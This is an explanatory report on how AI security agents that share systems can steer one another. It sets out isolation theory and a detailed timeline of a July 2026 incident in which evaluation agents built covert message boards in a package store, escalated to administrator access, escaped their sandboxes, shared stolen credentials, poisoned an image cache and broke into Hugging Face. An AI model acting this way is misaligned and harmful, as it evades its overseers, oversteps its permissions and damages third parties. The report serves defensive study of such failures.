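# Isolating cybersecurity AI agents that share systems, so that one agent's output cannot steer another

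## What security agents share and how one can steer another

An AI agent is a language model that carries out an assigned task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a command shell or a web browser, and using each result to choose its next action. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), a study of agents on capture-the-flag hacking exercises, places an agent's working memory in a scratchpad inside the prompt, where reasoning and tool output accumulate. Any text that enters the scratchpad, whoever wrote it, can therefore affect the agent's next action.

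Organisations use agents for four broad kinds of security work. The first is finding vulnerabilities. In the benchmark *CyberGym* (2025), an agent receives the description of a known flaw and the unpatched code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The benchmark's developers also ran agents on 431 open-source projects and found 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities. The second is penetration testing, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes early systems that only suggested next steps to a human tester. Newer systems carry out the reconnaissance and the attack themselves. The third is alert triage, which is defensive. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes agents that sort the alarms reaching a company's security operations centre, add context, and escalate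 or close each one. The fourth is capability evaluation, in which AI developers measure how well a model can attack software, often before its release.

Operators confine the code that agents run to a sandbox, a restricted environment that is usually a container or virtual machine. Many sandboxes run side by side, and most can reach some shared service, such as a package store or a log database. An artefact is anything an agent leaves there for others to read or run, such as a file, a log entry, a password or a directory name. Steering occurs when one agent's output changes another's goals, beliefs or actions in a way its operator did not intend. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged messages through a shared package store, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

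### Separate runs and teams

No information should pass between runs in a capability evaluation, though this is hard to achieve. The score is supposed to measure what one model can do alone, and a hint from another run spoils it even if the hint is harmless and correct. Penetration tests for different clients need the same separation to protect confidentiality.

Teams of agents need a different standard, because their members have to exchange output. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), developers split a test among specialised subagents because a single model's performance degrades as its context fills up, and a subagent that handles only one phase can keep a narrower focus. *AWE* (2026) describes a system called MAPTA, which has a coordinator that plans, sandbox agents that execute commands in a separate container for each job, and a validation agent that must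 run attack code from its teammates to see whether candidate exploits work. Triage teams exchange findings too. The agents in *CORTEX* (2025) send each other structured messages and check each other's claims, but according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), most such systems use one continuously updated context that every agent both reads and writes. The operator of a team therefore has to decide what form the agents' output should take, how to mark its origin, and what the receiving agent may do with it.

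The same model may work both with and without a tool for collaborating with other agents. OpenAI (2026) reports in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it trains its frontier models to delegate work to subagents and exchange information with them through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents improvised their own channels during training runs in which the tool was switched off, which OpenAI believes happened because this training generalised. On this account, withholding the tool does not remove the habit of communicating.

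### What they share

Security work needs compilers, libraries and debugging tools, so a sandbox that could reach nothing outside itself would be easy to isolate but of limited use. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attack skills, routed each agent's outgoing network traffic through a proxy that blocked everything except package installation from two public repositories and the downloads needed to build a browser component. OpenAI went further and placed internal package mirrors, including the commercial product Artifactory, between its sandboxes and the public registries. It intended these shared mirrors partly as a safety measure, to allow installation with less direct contact with the outside, and partly to make the service more reliable.

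| Shared system | Why operators share it | How one agent's artefact reaches another |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Sandboxes can install software without contacting public registries | Other agents list, download or install what it holds |
| Web or image cache | Many runs need the same pages or container images, under central control | A later request returns whatever the cache holds under that name |
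| Credentials | Every run can use the package mirror without an account of its own | Runs act as one user, and agents can pass on other credentials they find |
| Target host | Members of a penetration-testing team work on the same system | Files, accounts and changed settings remain for the next agent |
| Logs and threat intelligence | Triage agents need evidence about the same events | An entry that one agent causes becomes another's evidence |
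| Ticket queue | A case and its history pass to whoever handles it next | The next agent reads the earlier verdict and the reasons for it |
| Memory store | Later steps need not repeat failed attempts | Old notes and results re-enter a prompt |

Memory exists to carry text from one step to another. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) gives the example of AutoPentester, which feeds earlier test results into later decisions so that the agent does not start again from the description of the target. Incalmo keeps a lasting record of the machines it has found as its agents move through a network. Agents may create such a store themselves if nobody provides one. OpenAI found that some agents in training wrote notes into shared infrastructure, often as external memory or to test the system. Agents that came across another agent's notes sometimes inferred that other agents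 were present.

A package store can become an unintended channel for information between agents, even through ordinary use. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, examined the July incident, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) points out that Artifactory does not isolate its users' activity. Agents could notice what others were installing before any of them tried to communicate.

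### Three forms of steering

An artefact has no effect until another agent, or the machine that agent runs on, reads or executes it. Different controls apply depending on whether it is read or executed.

In the most familiar case, one agent writes an instruction and another reads and obeys it. During the July incident, one agent posted assignments for others, and METR found that some agents took them on and delegated parts of the work.

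An agent may also act on a claim or credential it reads, even without an instruction to do so. One OpenAI agent took a credential that a peer had posted and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Mistakes can spread the same way. If a triage agent wrongly records that a suspicious address belongs to the company's backup server, the next agent may close a genuine alert because of that note. A filter that searches for commands would miss both the credential and the mistaken note.

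A file or an image is dangerous because it can be executed. One OpenAI agent made an image and caused a shared cache to store it under the name of a trusted one. A later request for the trusted image could have started the substitute automatically, without a language model reading anything, so better judgement by the model would not have helped. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload downloaded or ran the image. Agents may also choose to run what they find. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) compared the offensive agents of its day to unskilled hackers in their willingness to run untrusted code from remote sources.

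### Outsiders, peers and hostile material

Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) attributes the problem to the model being unable to reliably distinguish authoritative instructions from untrusted content. An injection is direct if it is in input given straight to the model, such as a user's message, and indirect if it is in content the agent obtains while working, such as a webpage, a retrieved record or a tool's response. It can affect which tool the agent chooses and what values the agent passes to that tool.

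The attacker in this research is typically an outsider. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), for example, the attacker controls neither the user's input nor the operator's instructions, and depends on the agent to fetch the planted text. The paper cautiously assumes that the attacker knows how the system works, including its prompt templates and available tools.

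A peer agent is better placed than an outsider to steer another agent. It may already have permission to write to the shared service. If it is working on the same benchmark, it has the same tools and much the same prompt as its reader, so it already has the knowledge that an outsider is only assumed to have. It may also steer its reader without any hostile purpose, by leaving a note for later, asking for a missing file or reporting a result, perhaps truthfully. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* cites studies in which agents conformed to earlier responses and an early error spread through the state they shared. Those studies show that agents can be steered without an attacker, but they covered general reasoning and coordination tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about security work. A detector built to recognise malicious text may well miss a peer's unintentional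 error. An outsider's text could also take over one agent, whose output would then reach its teammates as an ordinary report.

All of this is harder to control in security work, partly because the agents hold powerful tools and evaluators often remove the usual restraints to measure what a model can do. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with deployment safeguards disabled. They had little choice, because when they restored OpenAI's default filters for one model, GPT-5.5, the filters stopped 88.2% of its attempts before the first tool call.

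Security agents cannot simply avoid hostile material. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) showed in *Cybersecurity AI* that a malicious web server could use its replies to hijack an agent that was probing it, potentially giving the attacker access to the agent's own system. An office assistant can refuse to open suspicious pages, but a penetration-testing agent may be assigned to examine them. Triage agents face a milder version of the problem because the logs they read include text that attackers supply, such as the name a visiting program gives for itself.

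Exploit code is also hard to filter because it is legitimate content in security work. A filter that removed everything resembling an attack would remove the code that MAPTA's validation agent needs to validate. The operator has to let the code through and limit where it can run.

### ExploitGym

The agents in the July incident were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark whose design helps to explain why they had reason to look beyond their own sandboxes. Its 898 tasks are based on real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each task, the agent receives the source code, the compiled software, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the patch. The agent must develop that input into an exploit that runs code with unauthorized privileges. The vulnerable software runs on a separate target,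 which the agent can attack repeatedly and reset to a clean state.

An agent proves success by submitting a flag, a secret string that the target environment generates for the task. The flag is outside the agent's authorised scope and no legitimate interface gives access to it, so an agent that submits the correct string has normally broken in. The scoring rules of Wang and colleagues also require the exploit to have relied on the specified vulnerability. A second AI agent judges this by reading the full record of the run and the files the first agent produced. The benchmark's standard prompt to the agents states the requirement to use the specified vulnerability, according to an extract in the blog post *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*.

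The second check changes the results considerably. Within a two-hour limit, and with standard defences switched off, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the intended vulnerability for only 120 of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and used the intended vulnerability for 157. In the other successful runs, the agent exploited a different flaw. Sometimes it came across a more useful bug nearby, and more rarely it decided that the given one was hopeless and searched for another. Wang and colleagues consider this an important sign of capability. It is also a reason to expect agents to find flaws in the services around them.

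Some tasks have no intended solution. The benchmark draws on bugs from real software, many of them found by fuzzing (automated testing with unusual inputs), and a bug that crashes a program does not always let an attacker run code. Some of the kernel tasks come with known exploits, but Wang and colleagues did not have a reference solution for every task and say that some may be impossible.

Estimates of how many of the benchmark's tasks are solvable differ. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* cites the benchmark's authors as saying that 60–70% are solvable with standard defences off. OpenAI reports that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks in its internal evaluations. That leaves 78% with at least one correct answer, which is above the authors' estimate. Scoring may explain the difference. METR understands that OpenAI did not implement the judge's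 check, in which case a flag obtained through another vulnerability would have counted as correct.

An agent with an impossible task still has its tools and the rest of its budget. Once it has tried every way it can find to exploit the specified vulnerability, the only ways left to get the flag are ones the designers did not intend, including using anything helpful that another agent has left accessible.

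## What computer-security theory says isolation must guarantee

Between 1973 and 1992, researchers worked out what it means to isolate programs and users that share one computer. Those programs were far simpler than language models, but the problem was much the same. Several parties use the same machine, nobody can be sure that all of them are trustworthy, and each leaves traces that the others can find.

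Suppose two agents respond to a break-in at a company. Agent A scans a machine that the intruder still controls and writes a report. Agent B reads the report, then uses administrator credentials to log in to the company's other servers, look for similar signs of intrusion and make repairs. The operator wants the report to influence B. But the intruder controls what the scanned machine sends back, and could plant text that passes through A's report and leads B to damage a server. Information could also travel the other way, if B left a password where A or the intruder could find it.

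The operator can label each item for confidentiality (who may learn it) and integrity (how far others may rely on it).

| Item | Secret? | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions to A and B | No | High |
| Replies from the hostile machine | No | Low |
| A's report | No | Low |
| B's credentials | Yes | High |
| Settings of the company's other servers | Yes | High |

The report has low integrity even if A wrote every word of it, because its content depends on the hostile machine's replies.

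### Confinement and covert channels

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the data leaking to the program's owner. A confined program may pass information only to its caller. Lampson pointed out that wrong answers give the customer evidence of a fault, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

Lampson sorted the ways a program can leak data into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places that one program can write and another can read, such as a file, a message to another process, or the program's own memory, where it can keep the data until its owner next calls it. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, in which it can encode the data. Covert channels are effects that nobody meant to carry information, such as the load on the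 system, which one program can vary so that another can measure the slowdown. Later writers used "covert" more broadly. A technical bulletin for the operating system Multics, for example, describes a "storage covert channel" in which one process fills a shared table and another checks whether it is full. A shared package store is a storage channel in Lampson's 1973 sense, and agents that can write plain sentences in it can pass messages without encoding them.

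The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. Lampson thought this impractical because even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can leak information. Instead, he would let a confined program call another program if the customer either trusts that program not to help with a leak or confines it too. An agent's isolation therefore also depends on every service its sandbox can call.

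For channels that have to stay open, Lampson's rule was that the caller should determine what goes into them, which he called masking. Suppose B sometimes needs A to repeat a scan. A free-text request could carry a password. The operator could instead make B choose one of 256 machines and one of four types of scan. That leaves 1,024 possible requests, so each can carry at most ten bits of information. Lampson noted that restricting the form of a bill would similarly limit it to a few bits or tens of bits. But a 256-bit key would fit into 26 of B's requests, so the operator has to limit their number as well as their form.

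In a 1975 comment on the confinement problem, Steven Lipner concluded, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, that operators can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seems to reduce performance unreasonably. To hide timing, for example, each program would have to see a clock that depended only on its own activity. This suggests securing shared storage first in agent sandboxes. A shared directory can also deliver a page of instructions to an agent that was not expecting any, whereas a timing signal carries little information and is useful mainly to a receiver that knows how to decode it.

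### Least privilege and least common mechanism

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a complete isolation system as one that separates its users into compartments, with no flow of information or control between them. Runs in a capability evaluation need complete isolation. Agents A and B cannot be completely isolated because B must read A's report. Two design principles from the same paper apply both to teams like theirs and to separate runs.

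Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges its job requires. A needs to reach the hostile machine and write one report, so it should hold no credentials. B needs credentials for the servers it will repair, but not for the payroll system. Least privilege doesn't stop the report from steering B, but it limits what B can do once steered.

Least common mechanism means that users should share as little machinery as possible. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* explains that a shared mechanism may let users communicate or interfere with each other in ways nobody intended. A and B have to share the report, but they do not need a common package cache, home directory or login.

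The number of possible paths grows quickly with the number of users. If 1,200 agents can all read and write the same store, each can affect 1,199 others, for a total of 1,200 × 1,199 = 1,438,800 directed pairs. If the operator divides the agents into cells of ten, each with its own store, an agent can affect only nine others, and the total falls to 1,200 × 9 = 10,800, less than 1% of the original. Cells of 100 would leave 118,800. These totals count possible paths, and most pairs may never exchange anything.

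The reduction depends on the cells sharing nothing else. If they all install software from one writable package store, the number goes back to 1,438,800, even if the operator has divided everything else. A store that is read-only for agents avoids this, as long as it doesn't reveal what other agents have downloaded.

### How far steering can spread

A steered agent may write something that steers others. Whether this process dies out depends on how many agents read its output and how likely each of them is to be steered. Assume, for illustration, that 50 agents read each steered agent's output and that each reader has a 5% chance of being steered. Each steered agent then steers 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 others on average. In a cell of ten agents, where nine others read each output, the average is 9 × 0.05 = 0.45.

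The threshold is 1 because each round multiplies the number of newly steered agents by this average. At 2.5, one steered agent leads on average to 2.5 more in the first round, 6.25 in the second and about 16 in the third, and growth continues until few unsteered agents remain. About one chain in ten would still die out early by chance. At 0.45, the first three rounds add an average of 0.45, 0.20 and 0.09 agents, and the expected total, including the first agent, is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8.

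By the same arithmetic, a filter must keep the chance per reader below 2% with 50 readers, below 11% with nine, and below about 0.08% if all 1,199 other agents read everything. An operator who cannot improve the filter can get a similar benefit from smaller cells.

All this assumes that readers respond independently, which is doubtful for agents, because copies of one model with similar prompts are likely to respond alike. A 5% average could mean that every message steers one reader in twenty, or that one message in twenty steers every reader and the rest steer none. In the second case, a message that works, and that agents pass on unchanged, will steer every agent that can read it. An average of 0.45 then offers little reassurance, but the cell still limits the damage to ten agents, because its boundary does not depend on how they respond.

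Readers also overlap, which slows the spread because steering the same agent twice doesn't increase the number of steered agents. But an agent may be easier to persuade if several peers make the same claim, and a file gains readers the longer it stays in the store.

### Integrity labels

The confinement problem is about secrets getting out, whereas the danger with A's report is bad information getting in. Kenneth Biba addressed this danger in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force. He distinguished direct sabotage, such as overwriting a database, from indirect sabotage, in which the victim uses data or a program that an attacker has supplied. He compared the first to a knife attack and the second to poison hidden in food. To prevent indirect sabotage, a system has to track where information originally came from and what path it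 took. An access list is not enough, because it records who may write to a file but not what the writer had read beforehand.

Biba's model gives every program and file an integrity level. Its main policies all stop a program from modifying anything with a higher level than its own, but they differ on what the program may read.

Under strict integrity, a program may read only data whose integrity level is at least as high as its own, and may write only to data whose level is no higher than its own. The MITRE report proves that information then cannot move from a lower level to a higher one, however many programs and files it passes through. A and its report both have low integrity, so A may write the report. B has high integrity, so it may not read the report. This protects the servers from the intruder's text but also prevents B from doing its job.

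Under the low-water mark policy, B may read the report, but doing so lowers B's level to the report's, and B can no longer change the servers. Biba thought this made programming awkward, since a program could lose access to files it needed and regain it only by restarting. Restarting is easier for an agent because its operator can open a new session with an empty scratchpad. The new session would restore B's old level but contain nothing from the report, so the operator would still have to decide what information to give B.

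The ring policy lets B read anything and keep its level. B must then check whatever it reads, and Biba expected somebody to verify that the program did so properly. An operator who lets an agent keep its credentials while freely reading its teammates' messages is in effect following the ring policy, usually without comparable verification.

Biba also described an audit version that blocks nothing but marks each file with the lowest integrity level of any information that could have affected it. If A's report turned out to be false, an operator could use these marks to narrow the search for files it had contaminated.

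Labels based on an agent's sources miss errors the agent makes itself. According to *Access Control*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad information even if it has read none. If A misreads a clean scan and reports an intrusion, no label on its inputs would reveal the mistake. A's level therefore has to reflect both its own reliability and the reliability of its sources.

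### Combining labels

B handles secrets and low-integrity data together, so the operator needs a rule for combining labels. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplied one. Her model has a set of classes, a relation → for the flows that the policy permits, and an operation ⊕ that gives the class of a result computed from several inputs. If a program computes something from x and y and stores it in z, the policy must permit:

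class(x) ⊕ class(y) → class(z)

The classes form a lattice, a finite ordering in which any two classes have a lowest class that data from both may flow into. Permission is transitive, so if data may flow from x to y and from y to z, it may flow from x to z. Denning showed that this makes a sequence of operations secure if each operation is secure, so a system can check them one at a time.

A and B need only two marks: S for secret and U for untrusted, meaning low integrity. These give four classes (neither mark, S, U, and both), and data may flow only to a destination cleared for every mark the data carries. One scheme can cover both secrecy and integrity because, as Ray (2018) observes, the standard rules for the two are equivalent, with the direction of flow reversed. A's report carries U and B's credentials carry S, so once B has used both, its output carries both marks. B may then change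 neither the servers, which are cleared only for S, nor the shared report store, which is cleared only for U. Its output can go only to a destination cleared for both marks, such as a member of the company's security staff.

Information can also flow without anyone copying it. If y starts out nonzero and a program runs "if x = 0 then y := 0", anyone who then looks at y learns whether x was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Denning called this an implicit flow, and an agent's decisions create many of them. If B reads the report and decides to log in to server 4, the login command may contain none of the report's words, so a filter that looks for copied text would find nothing.

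Denning describes a theoretical machine, designed by Fenton, that handled implicit flows by raising a program's label when the program entered a conditional section and restoring the old label when it left. A language model has no equivalent point at which the old label can safely be restored, because once the report is in B's scratchpad, it may affect any later action. The only safe assumption is that everything B does carries U until the operator starts a fresh session. Labels therefore accumulate, and a long-running agent may end up allowed to do very little. Even tracking labels this strictly misses covert channels such as system load, which Denning's model excludes.

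### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse its access when every permission is set correctly. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it collected usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

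The compiler had authority from both the company and the user but no way to indicate which it was using, so it used the company's permission to open a file the user had chosen. Similarly, B's credentials come from the operator, but a name in A's report can determine which server B uses them on. Checking B's identity does not prevent this, because B is entitled to log in.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access a particular object. The user would have to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and an ordinary user would have no ticket for the billing records. Similarly, the operator could give B a ticket for server 4 along with the assignment to repair it. If A's report then mentioned server 9, B could not log in there.

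Capabilities would not stop the report from misleading B about what to do on server 4. They may also work less well for agents than for compilers. The compiler's code already kept its two purposes separate and lacked only a way to specify to the operating system which purpose each request served. An agent with capabilities from several sources has to choose which to use based on a scratchpad that mixes everyone's requests.

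### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines the result that isolation should achieve, regardless of the mechanism used. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

They modelled the shared system as a machine that starts in a fixed state and receives commands from its users, each of which may change the state. Let w be any sequence of commands, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees after it. Let purge(w, G) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with group H if, for every sequence w and every user u in H:

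out(w, u) = out(purge(w, G), u)

Suppose A scans the hostile machine and writes its report, and B then opens the report and sees the text. Without A's commands, B would get a message that no such file exists. The outputs differ, so A interferes with B. B does not interfere with A if A would see exactly the same things without B's commands. B would interfere if the store showed A that somebody had opened the report. In Goguen and Meseguer's example, some users can create or change a file but must not interfere with a user u. If the file did not exist at the start, the system must always show u that it does not exist, whatever those users have done since.

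The definition covers every possible sequence of commands, so it applies whatever the agents intend and however capable they are. It also covers things that operators may not think of as messages, such as the error returned when a name is already taken. An evaluation of 1,200 separate runs should meet the definition for all 1,438,800 directed pairs of runs.

Nobody can test every sequence, so engineers need conditions that they can check one command at a time. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, presents a theorem that provides them. Call two states of the system "alike for B" if B's view of them is the same. A does not interfere with B if:

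- states that are alike for B always give B the same output;
- they remain alike for B after the same command;
- no command from A changes how the state looks to B.

Uploading a package to a store with a public listing violates the last condition, because the upload changes what other agents see when they open the listing.

Purdue University's *Assignment #2* (2005) notes that the 1982 model is mainly for deterministic systems, which always respond to the same commands in the same way. Real infrastructure varies with load and network delays, and language models usually generate text partly at random. A tester would therefore have to compare how often each output occurs with and without the other agents, which takes many runs and can miss rare effects.

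### Cooperation, and text that is both data and instruction

Strict noninterference would make A and B useless as a team, because any useful report from A changes what B sees. Rushby's main subject was a looser kind of policy, in which information may pass only through specified components. One of his examples is a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. The body of each message passes through an encryption unit, and the address header passes through a bypass. An action on the unencrypted side may affect the network side only if one of these two components acts in between.

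The operator could put a checking program between A and B in the same way. It might accept an address, a file's digital fingerprint and a severity from one to five, and reject everything else. Engineers could then try to prove that A has no other route to B. That proof would not show that the checker lets the right things through, which Rushby treats as a separate problem. If the intruder can get the fingerprint of a legitimate program into the report, B may delete that program from every server, even though the report is correctly formatted and contains no instructions.

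The remaining difficulty is B itself. The MITRE report treats executing a file as equivalent to reading it, because a program obtains its instructions by observing them. This is a simplification for an ordinary computer, where a program can read a text file without running it as code, but it is nearly literally true for a language model, which has no reliable internal boundary between data and instructions. A note saying that a passage is only data is more text that the model may ignore. Software outside the model therefore has to enforce the labels, as some recent agent systems attempt, and treat anything B does after reading the report as possibly influenced by the intruder. Theory does not provide the rate at which a model obeys planted text, so only experiments can replace the assumed 5% with a measured figure.

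## Infrastructure records of the July 2026 OpenAI incident

The most detailed public record of agents influencing one another through shared infrastructure is a technical report by OpenAI, which was running the agents. OpenAI published it on 26 August 2026, five weeks after first disclosing the incident, and it gives times to the minute for dozens of events. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings, but the report is still OpenAI's own account, and outsiders' records can confirm only part of it.

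### The intended design

OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container, with tools such as a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. A separate layer controlled which networks each container could reach, and its settings varied between workloads. Some runs had no internet access. Others could view web pages through a service called WebCache, which applied central rules. The ExploitGym runs had no direct internet access but could install software through Artifactory, which fetched packages from public registries and kept copies.

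OpenAI's shorter summary of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says the company meant its agents to remain isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. The network controls seem to have had a different purpose. The risks that OpenAI names for them in the technical report are uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into a model's network activity. These all concern traffic going from a sandbox to somewhere it should not, rather than one sandbox leaving something for another.

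Many workloads also used the same Artifactory credential. OpenAI's chronology calls it a reader credential, but agents could write files with it, and OpenAI states that they did so without exploiting any vulnerability. All these runs appeared in Artifactory as one user, so each could read or write anything the others could. Artifactory's own log could not show which run had written a file unless some other detail, such as a network address, identified it.

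### From a stray file to administrator access

According to OpenAI's chronology, an agent first wrote a file to the store at 07:59 UTC on 20 April, but the narrative in the same report starts on 8 May. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) lists events from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in early August. His list begins on 7 May with the start of a training run. Investigators may have found the April file after the talk, but OpenAI does not explain why the dates differ or describe the file.

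On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the documents through server-side request forgery, an attack that gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. The attempt failed but left a file in the store.

Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that was missing from its environment. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it wrote a note in Artifactory asking for someone to upload it. From 13 May, other agents exploring the store found notes like this one and added their own requests, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

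The first message board consisted of ordinary files, written with a credential that OpenAI had issued, so it didn't depend on any vulnerability. OpenAI's summary attributes the sandbox's failure to previously unknown vulnerabilities, which agents chained together even though OpenAI had tested the sandbox. Those vulnerabilities explain how agents reached the internet, but the record of the channel between agents better fits the explanation in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. In it, the security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) blames bad design, because OpenAI isolated the agents but left a networked component that all of them could reach.

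On 26 May, agents succeeded with request forgery and reached the internet through Artifactory, relying partly on information from the message board. An internal OpenAI team noticed activity on the board and forbidden internet access at around the same time, but this did not lead OpenAI to close the channel. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload with access to WebCache used exposed Hugging Face accounts to set up a relay to the wider internet. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion.

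OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June. According to Willison, that model could benefit from messages left by earlier models. By 17 June, the channel had spread to a second Artifactory instance, where agents were sending messages back and forth.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation used the shared credential to get administrator access. They exploited a flaw in how an old part of Artifactory checked and renewed login tokens. Within 22 minutes, they had created two administrator accounts. They then installed plug-ins that let them run commands inside the service.

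Administrator access increased the danger to other runs. An agent with ordinary access could leave a file that someone might read, but an agent with administrator access could potentially replace software that other sandboxes would install without checking it. OpenAI does not report that agents did this in June.

### An alert, an outage and a rebuild

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June about a scan for open network ports inside the research environment. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route into the rest of the network. This diagnosis was correct and came two weeks before the first code ran on Hugging Face's servers, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

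Stopping the run would have ended those agents' activity, but the administrator accounts were already in the store and would have remained there. A proper response would have had to examine the shared service as well as the sandboxes.

Agent activity overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and the plug-ins. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt instance came online at 01:16 on 6 July.

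OpenAI made three main changes:

- it removed the shared credential from new research workloads;
- it blocked the vulnerable routes into Artifactory that it knew about;
- it restricted the types of request that agents could send.

The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. OpenAI reported the token flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

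The new restrictions appeared to work on 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. But an attempt succeeded at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the store had come back online. At 16:01 the same day, an agent posted the first message on a new board.

Agents had written their earlier messages inside files. They then began creating directories named with the message, so that any agent listing the directories could read it. As more agents joined, they developed conventions for sorting messages, addressing particular peers, sharing tools and settling conflicts between their actions.

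### Why the fixes did not close the channel

Removing the credential did not keep the agents out, because Artifactory accepted requests without one. The agents could still read from the store and write to it, and OpenAI reports that one agent created the new message directories with unauthenticated requests. The change may have made their activity harder to trace, since anonymous requests do not include even a shared account name.

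OpenAI blocked the Artifactory functions that agents had already misused and restricted some types of request, but it left directory creation open. A sandbox that only installs packages needs very few of Artifactory's many functions. An allowlist that permitted only downloads of approved packages would have blocked directory creation, even if nobody had foreseen that a directory name could be a message.

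Many flaws also remained undiscovered. In a separate post, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff. An operator that fixes each flaw only after an agent has used it will always act too late to prevent that first use.

Agents can use a directory name as a channel because it can hold a sentence. A 100-character name made from 37 symbols (26 letters, ten digits and an underscore) can carry up to 100 × log₂ 37, or about 521 bits, and agents can create more than one directory. In the earlier example of the two agents, the restricted request could name one of 256 machines and one of four scans, so it carried at most ten bits.

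The rebuilt store failed the test of noninterference because creating a directory that others can list changes what they see, just as uploading a package does. This is true whether or not anyone is logged in and whether or not the software has a bug.

The fixes were better suited to the problem the responders thought they had on 5 July, which was an outage and an administrator-level compromise. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although staff had identified it on 27 June. The fixes partly worked against the compromise. After the rebuild, agents tried to regain administrator privileges but did not succeed until 13 July, through a different flaw in how Artifactory processed Ruby packages.

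Training may also have helped the channel return. The agents that built the new board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and the unintended internet access were available. Deleting the messages could not remove whatever the model had learned during that training. The size of this effect is unknown because OpenAI did not compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the board.

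On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes. One tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. It then went through Artifactory, which needed its own internet connection to fetch packages. The controls worked as designed, but an agent that could direct Artifactory's requests could use that connection.

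### The Hugging Face intrusion

Agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent used a file-disclosure flaw to read secrets from a Hugging Face production server, and 26 minutes later live production credentials were on the board. Agents in separate evaluations reproduced the method, and an agent in another run used a credential from the board to obtain more credentials. That afternoon, an agent executed its first command on Hugging Face's systems by exploiting a template-injection flaw, which lets user-supplied text run as code on a server. By 13 July, agents had executed code on 41 of the company's dataset-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code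 repositories. OpenAI says the agents went from executing code on one worker to having high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

### Artefacts that outlived their purpose

The agent began poisoning Artifactory's image cache on 9 July. The cache could interpret the same request one way when fetching an image from outside and another way when choosing the name to store it under, so it stored the agent's image under the name of a trusted CyberGym image.

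The agent was trying to make its assigned target start from the substitute, which would have given the agent control of the target and let it complete its task. It was not trying to reach other agents, but because runs shared the cache, the substitute could have put the agent's code into many other targets. The lack of evidence that any other workload ran the image is reassuring, but it does not prove that none did, because OpenAI does not say how complete its download records were.

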